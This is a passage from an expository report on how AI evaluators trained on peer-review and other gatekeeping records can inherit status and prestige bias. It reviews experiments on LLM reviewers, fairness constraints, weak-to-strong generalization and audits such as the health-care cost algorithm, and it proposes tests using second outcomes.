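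A stricter prompt instructed the models not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the models did not become consistently less sensitive to framing, so developers can't assume that an instruction to ignore style will work.

The reported science stayed only approximately the same. The rewriting models could reorganise the text and change captions and tables, while the automatic checks covered structural items such as citations and equations. Some versions may simply have made the results easier to find.

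Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, made narrower changes and checked the content more closely. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR papers to sound more confident or more cautious. It also produced versions with features typical of native and non-native academic English, all of them grammatical. Six models reviewed the results.

All six models favoured the confident version over the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. None of the models had a statistically significant preference between native and non-native style. To check that the test could detect such a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to language. Those models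 then favoured the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

The first result looks more like a penalty for unusual caution than a reward for confident rhetoric, as the researchers describe it. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Hedges can also carry information. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer who can't inspect the data might reasonably take the authors' doubts seriously.

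Guo tried a related change on 21 papers, deleting the authors' statements of limitations. For comparison, Guo deleted the same amount of background text from the same papers. The average difference in three models' rankings was under 1.5 percentile points and could be due to chance, so admitting limitations did little to lower the papers' rankings.

These experiments are relevant to status only if writing style correlates with an author's standing. Language background is a plausible link between the two, since authors from countries with higher English proficiency did better at *Functional Ecology* when referees saw their names, but the models were least sensitive to language background. Neither team measured whether authors at prestigious institutions frame their claims differently. The reviewing models were general-purpose, and an evaluator trained on a gatekeeping record may have learned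 other preferences.

### Rules that reviewers leave unstated

Reviewers may reward qualities they never mention. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for these unstated criteria in the scores of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They showed a language model pairs of papers with clearly different scores and asked why the higher-scoring paper might seem stronger. The model then checked each reason against 5,000 pairs and proposed new reasons for the pairs that remained unexplained.

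Without any papers, the model mostly suggested conventional virtues such as theoretical rigour. The reasons that best fitted the real pairs were more often about storytelling and how a paper was positioned in the literature. Once the model had seen the pairs, the five reasons that gained the most made up 61% of its explanations, but only 21% of the points in human reviews. Reviewers tended to mention the reasons that the model suggested readily without data (a correlation of 0.49), but the correlation between how often they mentioned a reason and how many pairs it explained was slightly negative (−0.14).

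Bao and colleagues infer that human reviewers reward storytelling without saying so. This may be true, but the evidence is indirect. The final 20 reasons together explained 97% of pairs, but 20 unrelated reasons that each fit 16% of pairs by chance would do the same. A model that rates a paper highly may also rate its story highly, whatever the reviewers' reasons were.

They also argue that unwritten rules favour researchers at elite institutions, who already know how to frame a paper, though they did not analyse institutional prestige. If they are right, an evaluator trained on review scores would learn the unwritten rules along with the official ones, and its developers could miss this even after reading every review in the record.

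### Traces of identity in written reviews

Some evaluators learn from the text of reviews as well as the scores. Manzoor and Shah (2020) developed a way to find bias in that text in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, using ICLR's 2018 switch to anonymous submissions. They divided papers by whether at least one author was at an institution in the United States or Canada, then used a simple classifier to predict each paper's group from the words in its reviews.

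The first classifier might guess well only because the two groups study different topics. To account for this, the researchers had a second classifier guess the group from the paper's abstract, then divided the first classifier's performance by the second's. They measured performance as the probability that a classifier ranks a random paper from one group above a random paper from the other, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

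The ratio fell by 0.166 between 2017 and 2018 (95% interval 0.063 to 0.270), which suggests that reviewers had written differently about the two groups partly because they could see who the authors were. The gap in average ratings also shrank, from 0.67 points to 0.30. Neither measure changed significantly over the next two years, when the policy stayed the same. When papers were compared by whether they had any women among their authors, the switch had no significant effect on either measure, but the estimate from the review text was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

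However, the ratio can also fall for other reasons. If the classifier for reviews scores 0.60 in both years while the one for abstracts improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the ratio falls by 0.17 even though the reviews reveal as much as before. Manzoor and Shah also took affiliations from the papers in 2017 but from authors' email addresses in later years, so their way of sorting papers changed at the same time as the policy. Comparisons between later years can't show how much this change in sorting affected the results.

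### Testing an evaluator for hidden cues

None of these studies measured how well the text given to a trained evaluator reveals the rank of an author's institution. Developers could measure this fairly easily by labelling each paper according to whether it came from a highly ranked institution, then training a separate classifier to predict the label from exactly the text the evaluator receives. They should test the classifier on authors who were not in its training data, since it might otherwise learn only which topics belong to which people.

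The result gives an estimate of how much prestige bias an evaluator could pass on. Suppose the classifier's average probability that a paper comes from a ranked institution is 82% for papers that do and 18% for papers that don't, a difference of 64 points. If the original panel gave ranked institutions a 20-point advantage for equally good work, then by Islev and colleagues' rule an evaluator with the same information would pass on about 64% of that advantage, or 12.8 points. The stylistic marker in the four-group pool would produce these figures. A low result is reassuring only if the classifier is at least as good as the evaluator at reading papers.

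Even if the text reveals rank, the evaluator may not use it. To find out, researchers could have experts rate the same papers without names, then compare the evaluator's scores for papers with equal ratings. Prestige may be influencing the evaluator if it gives higher scores to the papers the classifier labels as typical of ranked institutions. The classifier's mistakes are especially useful because an evaluator that has learned what prestigious work looks like should give a higher score to a paper from an unknown college that looks prestigious, and a lower score to a paper from a famous laboratory that doesn't.

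The expert ratings must be precise, for the same reason that Stelmakh and colleagues gave in the dispute over WSDM. Suppose papers that look prestigious are one point better on average. If experts agree only as much as WSDM's reviewers did, papers matched on one expert's rating would still differ in quality by about 0.62 points, which would look like bias. Matching on the average of ten experts' ratings would reduce that difference to about 0.14. The experts might also favour polished writing, as the evaluator does, which would hide the bias, so it would help to have them rate plain summaries in a standard format.

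Rewriting can show whether style causes the difference. Researchers would rewrite each paper until the classifier's estimate of institutional rank changed substantially, and ask independent readers to confirm that the claims, evidence and clarity had not changed. The evaluator would score each version several times, because scores vary between runs. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper repeatedly, the scores typically varied by about half a point for four of the models and by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers would also need rewrites that don't change the classifier's estimate, since rewriting alone can change scores. As with identity swaps, running the test before and after training would show whether the record had added to the effect.

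A rewrite that preserves a paper's content also preserves its topic. If an evaluator favours subjects that famous groups happen to study, only comparing papers with equal ratings could reveal it.

### When a sign of wealth is also a merit

Large experiments often come from well-funded laboratories, so a classifier could use sample size to predict institutional rank. But a study with four times as many participants also has about half the margin of error, which makes its result more trustworthy. Rewarding the larger study is not status or prestige bias, because the studies themselves differ.

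How much an evaluator should reward a larger study depends on the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose two laboratories test the same idea, one with 1,600 participants and the other with 400. Experts who judge the strength of the finished studies give them 8 and 6, while experts who judge only the idea give both a 6. An evaluator that scores them 7.5 and 6 gives the larger study half a point too little by the first standard and 1.5 points too much by the second. Developers therefore have to choose the standard before they collect expert ratings, so that the experts rate the quality the evaluator is meant to measure.

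Gatekeepers also differ on how much credit scale deserves. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) quotes the reviewing guide of COLM, a language-model conference that asks reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale computing. An evaluator trained on COLM's decisions might learn to reward scale less than one trained on another venue's decisions. Citations can't settle the question. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which studied the processors reported in language-technology papers, warns against reading its associations as causal.

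Researchers can sometimes change a detail that suggests wealth without changing the evidence. For example, training a model on eight processors for one week takes about as much computation as training it on one processor for eight weeks. If two versions of a paper differ only in that detail, an evaluator that consistently prefers the eight-processor version is rewarding the equipment. This test would not work with the number of participants, because changing that number changes the strength of the evidence.

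## Training experiments with known or corrected bias

To measure how much of a record's bias an evaluator copied, researchers need to know how much bias the record contained. With real records they usually don't, so they add the bias themselves. They start with labels they treat as true, alter some of them by a known rule, train a model on the altered labels, and compare its output with the originals. Suppose they add one point to every high-status author's score. If the gap between high-status and low-status authors' predicted scores is then 0.6 points wider than in a model trained on the original labels, the model has copied 60% of the added bias. Islev and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in admissions scores.

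### Planted bias in defendants' records

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used synthetic data and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in one Florida county. They treated the COMPAS entries for whether each defendant reoffended within two years as true, then altered some of them with a probability that depended on the defendant's group. In the main version, they also dropped records until the true reoffending rate was the same in both groups.

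The researchers compared an ordinary classifier with three designed to treat the groups alike. The first had a penalty during training for giving the groups different average predictions. The second learned from reweighted examples. The third had the same penalty as the first, but computed on a large set of unlabelled cases. The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate than the ordinary one when measured against the altered labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. A developer who had only the altered labels might have rejected the better models.

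The result depends on the groups being truly equal. When the researchers left the real difference between the groups in the data, forcing equality reduced accuracy if the planted bias was small and improved it only if the bias was large. The same would apply to status if famous authors' work is better on average.

In another experiment, the training data lacked some of one group's positive examples, while the test data did not. The ordinary classifier was unfair to that group, but reweighting and the training-data penalty overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. To see how this can happen, suppose half of the papers by high-status authors and half of those by low-status authors are good, but an archive has lost some of the good low-status papers. Only 30 of its 100 low-status papers are good, compared with 50 of its 100 high-status ones. A model that must accept half of each group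 in the archive accepts the 30 good low-status papers and 20 of the 70 weak ones. Among new submissions, the same rule accepts every good low-status paper and two-sevenths of the weak ones, which is 64% of the group, compared with 50% of high-status papers.

The penalty on unlabelled cases avoided the overcorrection because those cases had the same mix as the test data. In a published review of *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019), a referee objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data is fair, which seemed a critical limitation. To use this method, a journal would need a pool of papers that neither editors' screening nor authors' decisions about where to submit had shaped, and such a pool seems hard to find.

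### When a fairness constraint finds the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a constraint can sometimes undo the bias completely. For example, suppose a model can use a paper's text to classify it as promising or unpromising, and that 90% of promising papers and 10% of unpromising ones are good. The record holds 300 papers by high-status authors, which the panel judged correctly, and 100 by low-status authors, of which the panel rejected 60% of the good ones. Half of each group's papers are promising.

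| Low-status papers | Number | Good | Accepted by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 50 | 45 | 18 |
| Unpromising | 50 | 5 | 2 |

A model that can use a different rule for each group will reject every low-status paper, because this matches the panel's decisions on 80 of the 100, while accepting only the promising ones would match on 66. But accepting only the promising ones is correct for 90 papers, compared with 50 for rejecting them all.

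The constraint that helps, equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of panel-accepted papers in each group. Accepting the promising papers satisfies it, because they make up 90% of the panel's acceptances in both groups (18 of 20 low-status papers and 135 of 150 high-status papers). Under this constraint, a model that rejected every low-status paper would also have to reject every high-status paper. That would remove 14 disagreements with the panel but add 120, so training produces the best rule even though the labels are still wrong.

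Blum and Stangl's result requires that the best rule accept the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in each. The panel's bias must also affect good low-status papers at random. If panels recognise outstanding work by unknown authors and miss only the borderline cases, the accepted papers are not a fair sample of the good ones. The proof also assumes unlimited data. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions, provided that the most accurate rule is itself fair and the bias meets certain conditions.

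The disadvantaged group must also be fairly small, which seems doubtful for low-status authors. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule, however severe the bias, if low-status authors wrote at most a quarter of the papers, the rule is wrong less than a third of the time, and some good papers keep their labels. But if the example had 300 low-status papers and 100 high-status ones, the best rule would disagree with the panel 112 times and rejecting everything would disagree 110 times, so the constrained model would reject every paper. A journal could prevent this by fixing the number of acceptances, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

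A slightly stricter constraint, equalized odds, also requires the model to accept the same share of each group's rejected papers. It fails in the example because the best rule accepts 10% of the high-status papers the panel rejected and 40% of the low-status ones. Many of those low-status papers are good ones that the panel mislabelled, but accepting them counts as an error under the constraint. Blum and Stangl say that requiring only equal acceptance rates also fails, which is true when papers are missing from the record. When the panel has only mislabelled papers, however, the best rule accepts half of each group, and the constraint selects it. This agrees with what Wick and colleagues found.

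Reweighting works in the example too. If each accepted low-status paper counts four times, accepted and rejected papers have equal weight in both groups. The promising low-status papers then carry a weight of 72 for acceptance and 32 against, so the model accepts them. Reweighting fails when a second bias hides the first. Suppose low-status authors expect rejection and hold back two-thirds of their weak papers. Of their 240 papers, 60 are good and 180 are weak, so they submit 60 of each. The panel rejects half the good papers and all the weak ones, accepting 30 of 120. If it also accepts a quarter of high-status papers, the two rates match and reweighting changes nothing, although half the good low-status papers have the wrong label.

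*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments by Wick and colleagues and concludes that reweighting corrects for missing cases but not for biased labels. This contradicts both their overcorrection result and Blum and Stangl's proof for mislabelled papers. The most likely explanation is that each analysis assumes something different about how the bias arose, and a developer with an ordinary archive cannot check which assumption holds.

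### Does a strong model copy a weak teacher's errors?

These classifiers were simple models with little knowledge beyond their training data. A large language model has learned a lot before it is trained on gatekeeping records, and might use this knowledge to recognise what the gatekeepers were trying to judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 70% with the small model's labels but would reach 80% with true labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

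The large models nearly always outperformed their teachers. On standard language tasks, the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. They recovered only about 10% on the task most like evaluating papers, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error. In one experiment, they represented science questions as lists of numbers. The teacher saw only the first part of each list and the student saw all of it, so the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly. It did, and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the labels instead contained random errors at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's own accuracy. It had removed the random errors, which correspond to e in the formula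 score = Q + bS + e, and kept the systematic ones, which correspond to bS. However, these teachers erred because they lacked information, not because they favoured anyone.

They also flipped labels in several patterns, always matching the weak model's error rate, and the results varied widely. When they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a weak model's natural mistakes. Like a status cue, length is easy to detect and irrelevant to the right answer.

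Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers, because they expect very capable models to be good at imitating people. They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method might suit an evaluator that makes better judgements than the editors. But the audits of general-purpose models found that most already favour prestigious authors, so greater confidence could replace a journal's bias with the model's own.

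### Systematic errors in later studies

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that in ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns its teacher's mistakes and the teacher's accuracy limits its own. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three ways a student can outperform its teacher in simple theoretical models. The student can compensate for a teacher that fitted its data too closely, it can have built-in tendencies that suit the task better, or it can combine easy features learned from the teacher with harder ones from its own pretraining. None of these would obviously remove a preference for famous authors that the student shares with its teacher.

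*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is the most relevant of these studies. It examines teachers that had seen few examples from a minority group, such as water birds photographed on land. In its theory, a student with enough data always beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both models' training data. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. Experiments on four image datasets supported the theory. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its gain. Adding more papers by unknown authors, all labelled by a teacher that judges them badly, might therefore do little good.

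They then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a penalty that is gentler on confident disagreement with the teacher. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and accuracy on the worst-served group also rose on average. When the teacher's data was unbalanced, the method worked partly by dropping minority examples, which an editor might find hard to defend to the affected authors.

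The teachers in this theory, however, learned from correct but noisy labels and had too few of them. More labelled data would therefore reduce their errors, but it would not reduce a gatekeeping panel's status bias.

*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of a weak teacher's labels to trust, since students inherit systematic mistakes unless the data allows a correction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly argues that, when choosing among several teachers, what matters is which of their errors reach the student, and that weighting teachers only by their own errors can produce arbitrarily bad results. A developer might thus do better with a panel that is right 70% of the time and errs at random than with one that is right 80% of the time but makes all its errors against unknown authors.

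*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) provides evidence from human labels. A reward model learns from people's choices between chatbot answers and then scores new answers, much as an evaluator scores papers. The researchers trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, then compared how well it predicted each choice with and without that choice in its training data. A large difference means that the model memorised the choice and didn't learn anything that would have predicted it.

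In one dataset, the answers came from 21 chatbots. The reward model was not given the chatbots' names, but the strongest predictor of its performance was which chatbot had written an answer. The model had apparently learned to recognise the chatbots' styles and to give higher scores to those that people usually preferred. On new pairs, it did much worse when people had rejected the answer from the chatbot they usually preferred. An evaluator that favours the style of famous laboratories would fail in the same way when an unknown author had written the better paper.

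In the other dataset, the model did badly on new choices by people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the model had memorised this trait through the group's prompts and preferences. But Verhoeven and colleagues planted no bias, and the popular chatbots probably did write better answers on average, so the study can't show how much of the preference for those chatbots' styles was a mistake.

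### Correcting for venue, and training on AI reviews

A few researchers have studied this problem using real academic records. *From Newborn to Impact* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents BA-Cite, a model that predicts how many citations a new computer-science paper will receive. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while predicting badly for papers in low-tier venues. BA-Cite groups papers by whether their venue is high-tier or low-tier and gives more weight to the group that currently has the larger error. When making a prediction, it uses the venue only to estimate the paper's early exposure, then predicts citations from that estimate and the paper's other features.

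Removing the weighting made the model much worse at ranking the top ten papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ranking score fell from 0.51 to 0.05 on one dataset and from 0.34 to 0.01 on the other. Prediction errors also rose.

However, BA-Cite still predicts citation counts, and it still uses the authors' reputations to do so. Suppose a paper in a minor venue deserves ten citations but gets five because nobody knows its author. BA-Cite is most accurate if it predicts five, and weighting the low tier more heavily pushes it harder towards that prediction. Although the method corrects unequal accuracy, its predictions still reproduce unequal treatment in the citations themselves.

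Review records are also changing as AI systems write more of the reviews. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 submissions. They then trained four more models on 2024 reviews, with the first model writing 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of them, and tested all four on 2,000 other papers.

| Share of AI-written reviews in training | 0% | 100% |
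|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Ratings of 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Papers officially rated 3 that the model rated 5 or 6 | 54.7% | 68.5% |

Most of the narrowing had already happened at 33%. Separate reviews of the same paper also became about 11% more alike. A second round of training on AI reviews made models' reviews still more uniform if the models' predecessors had also learned from AI reviews. But a round on official reviews alone left little lasting difference in how varied the models' reviews were.

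Ho and colleagues tried to repair the fully AI-trained model without retraining it. They used official reviews of 500 papers to find the average difference between the model's internal activity on official reviews and on its own reviews, then shifted that activity towards the official-review average. Agreement with official recommendations rose from 72.5% to 73.4%, compared with 74.6% for the model trained only on official reviews. The range of ratings widened a little, but separate reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

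The experiment didn't test for status bias. A narrower range of ratings could still make that bias matter more. If a famous name still adds half a point while the ratings of good and weak papers move closer together, the name will decide more cases. AI-written reviews also weaken the case for pooling, because one model's mistakes on a thousand papers may all be in the same direction.

### What each remedy requires

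Developers have four main ways to correct a biased record before or during training, and each depends on knowing something the record doesn't contain.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs | Which inputs carry the bias, and whether they also help to predict quality | The evaluator needs them to interpret other biased inputs |
| Reweighting examples | How labels went wrong and which cases are missing | The assumed cause is wrong, or a few cases get huge weights |
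| Constraining group differences | How much quality really differs between groups | The groups differ, or the record is missing cases |
| Relabelling by blinded experts | That the experts judge the target quality and can't tell who the author is | The experts share the original bias, or disagree too much |

Removing inputs is the easiest correction, but the remaining inputs can carry the same bias, as *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out. Removal can also hurt the people it should protect, such as researchers at unranked universities who had to do better work for each publication. Suppose that among researchers with five publications, the next papers of those at unranked universities deserve a 7 on average, and the next papers of those at ranked universities a 6. If 80% of these researchers are at ranked universities, an evaluator trained on fair labels but not told which universities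 are ranked will give everyone a 6.2. Researchers at unranked universities would then score 0.8 points lower than if the evaluator had been given that information.

Reweighting needs an estimate of how likely each case was to enter the record. A paper with a 2% chance of getting in must count 50 times to represent similar papers that didn't get in. If an editor accepted it by mistake, that mistake also counts 50 times in the evaluator's training. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that small probabilities make training unstable for this reason.

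Suppose 60% of high-status authors' papers are good, and 40% of low-status authors' papers are. A model constrained to accept half of each group must reject a sixth of the good high-status papers and fill a fifth of the low-status places with weak ones. Constraints also require the developer to know every author's status during training, so a developer who has deleted all trace of status can't apply one.

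Relabelling is the only one of the four remedies that collects new evidence about quality. The other three rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the same record. But relabelling is slow and expensive, and its estimates are rough. Suppose experts rate 100 papers from each group, and the difference between their rating and the recorded one has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimate of status bias then has a margin of error of about 0.55 points, so a bias of half a point could easily go undetected. Training on such a small sample alone might replace a precise, biased standard with a very noisy one. It would be better to use the sample to estimate the average bias, then correct the full record by that amount. If the experts recognise famous groups or share the panel's taste for fashionable topics, the correction will be too small, and the developer may wrongly conclude that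 the record was fair.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to plant a status bias in peer-review labels and measure how much of it a language model learns. The closest studies audit finished models without training them on a known bias. For example, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that, with the open model QwQ-32B, naming a highly ranked university lifted 21.4% of rejected papers above the cutoff and pushed only 3.2% of accepted papers below it. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't establish whether a model amplifies, mirrors or weakens human bias.

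Researchers could run the experiment with 5,000 ICLR abstracts and their average double-blind scores. They would treat those scores as the truth and add 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 points to papers from highly ranked universities. They would train one set of models on the abstract with a line naming the university, and another on the abstract alone. Five repeats of each combination would make 40 models, which would cost only about $400 at the price Gong and colleagues paid to fine-tune their smallest commercial model. A control set would get the same bonuses on randomly chosen papers, to show how much the score gap between universities varies by chance.

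All the models would then score the same new papers, written after the underlying model's release by authors absent from the training data. Suppose a one-point bonus widens the gap between universities by 0.95 points when the input includes the university and by 0.4 points when it includes only the abstract. The text alone would have transmitted 40% of the bias. The researchers could compare this share with the prediction from Islev and colleagues' rule. They should also try giving the bonus only to papers near the acceptance line, because the rule assumes the same bonus for every paper from a highly ranked university.

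The original scores may already contain some bias, but the models with no planted bonus would provide a baseline that includes it. The comparison would therefore still measure how much of the added bias the other models learned. Retraining the same 40 models with each remedy would show which one removes most of the bonus and how much it lowers accuracy on the original scores.

Researchers should measure decisions as well as scores. Suppose unknown authors' share of the top 20% is 40% when papers are ranked by their original scores and 30% when the bonus is included. If their share falls to 20% when the trained model ranks the papers, the model has doubled the effect of the bias on who gets in. This can happen when places are scarce, as in the four-group pool.

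## Checking evaluators against a second outcome

To check whether an evaluator's scores match the quality of the work, auditors need a second outcome, a measure of quality other than the gatekeeping decision. Accuracy on past decisions measures only how well the evaluator predicts gatekeepers, and an identity swap tests only whether it responds to a name. The best-known audit to use a second outcome examined an algorithm in American health care.

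### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. At the hospital that supplied the data, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

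The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs in the following year, using cost as a proxy label for need. The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare both cost and illness among people with equal scores.

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
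|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was nearly fair when measured by cost, but Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. The algorithm did not receive race as an input. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, because they received less of it. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that difference, and a developer who tested it only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

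The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

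| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identified patients who were both costly and ill, and a developer could have defended any of the labels, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a new label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

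Doctors could correct the algorithm but mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. An editor who reviews an evaluator's recommendations might not correct much either.

### The same audit for an evaluator

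For an evaluator trained on journal tiers, the tier corresponds to cost and target quality corresponds to illness. The audit would have four steps:

1. State the target quality and choose a second outcome before looking at any results.
2. Have the evaluator score papers that were not in its training data, and group those with nearly equal scores.
3. Within each group, compare the second outcome for high-status and low-status authors.
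4. Retrain the same model on the second outcome, using the same inputs, and list the papers that cross the acceptance line.

Suppose the evaluator gives a score of about 7 to 100 papers by high-status authors and 100 by low-status authors. Experts who can't see the names then give the high-status authors' papers an average rating of 6.4 and the low-status authors' papers an average of 7.0. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for the gap is about 0.4 points, so the gap of 0.6 is unlikely to be due to chance. At this score, the evaluator underrates papers by low-status authors relative to those by high-status authors.

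That result would not prove that the journal's editors were biased, because the evaluator may be using status in place of information that only the editors had.

The comparison can also miss a status bias. In the earlier example, a reader gave equal weight to an uncertain impression and to the group's average. Papers from ranked universities deserved a 6 on average and others a 5. An evaluator that reports only the impression will give some papers from each group a 7. Those from ranked universities will deserve 6.5 on average and the others 6, so the evaluator will look unfair to ranked universities in the audit. If the evaluator adds a full point for a ranked university, papers with equal scores will be equally good on average, and it will pass the audit. An identity swap would reveal the extra point. The two tests measure different things, so an auditor should run both.

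For the last step, suppose the journal has room for 200 papers out of 1,000. Low-status authors get 30 places from the evaluator trained on tiers and 60 from the one trained on expert ratings, and switching from the first to the second replaces 50 of the 200 papers. Retraining always reshuffles some papers, so the auditor should also train a second copy on the tiers and count how many papers move by chance. Reading the papers that moved may show which features the original evaluator scored highly, such as a topic or a kind of data. If experts can rate only a few hundred papers, the developer could combine their ratings with the tiers, as the manufacturer combined health with cost.

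Obermeyer and colleagues could measure every patient's health, whether or not the patient entered the programme. Auditing a journal or funder is much harder, because they usually know what happened only to the work they accepted.

### Work that barely passed

The outcome test compares how often accepted cases succeed, so it needs results only for those cases. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that the economist Gary Becker introduced it as an alternative to comparing acceptance rates, which can mislead when researchers can't adjust for everything the decision-maker knew.

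If an editor holds low-status authors to a higher bar, their barely accepted papers should later do better than those by high-status authors. If the bar is the same for everyone, the two groups' barely accepted papers should do about equally well. Researchers have applied this kind of comparison, called an outcome test, to policing, lending and scientific publication, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018).

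Auditors often don't know which cases barely passed, so they compare the average success of each group's accepted cases, which can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, a journal accepts 100 papers from each group, and a paper succeeds if another team confirms its result.

| Accepted papers | High-status authors | Low-status authors, same bar | Low-status authors, higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
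| Outstanding papers (90% chance of success) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Papers that barely passed | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of success for papers that barely passed | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Average for all accepted papers | 76% | 62% | 70% |

When the editor applies the same bar to everyone, low-status authors' accepted papers succeed less often on average, so comparing averages makes the editor appear to favour them. The editor still appears to favour them when the bar for their papers is ten points higher, which disadvantages them. This happens because the averages depend on how many outstanding papers each group submits as well as on the bar. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because most accepted cases aren't at the margin.

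In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina using a method that estimates each group's bar and its spread of risk together. They found that this problem arises in practice and could make the ordinary outcome test misleading. Simcoe and Waguespack's comparison of internet proposals by chairs and by other engineers also used averages, so it could have missed a lower bar for chairs if chairs wrote more of the outstanding proposals.

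An AI evaluator is easier to test than a human editor because the auditor knows every score and the exact cutoff. The auditor can take the papers just above the cutoff and compare the later success of those by higher-status and lower-status authors. This is the equal-score comparison, made at the score that decides acceptance. With a human editor, the referees' average score shows only roughly which decisions were close.

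If an evaluator ranks papers instead of scoring them, auditors can compare papers ranked next to each other. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) relies on the fact that in an unbiased ranking, a candidate should do at least as well on average as the one directly below. If low-status authors' papers regularly outperform the high-status authors' papers just above them, the ranking favours high-status authors. The test can miss a small bias, because even neighbours in a perfect ranking differ in quality. This is less of a problem in longer lists, where neighbours are closer in quality. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours differ by about 0.09 on average in a list of ten papers and by 0.01 in a list of a hundred.

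### Finding outcomes for rejected work

The outcome test can't show how good the rejected papers were, because selective labels leave out their outcomes. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants an evaluator to improve on the gatekeepers, since the improvement would come partly from accepting papers they turned down. There are three partial remedies.

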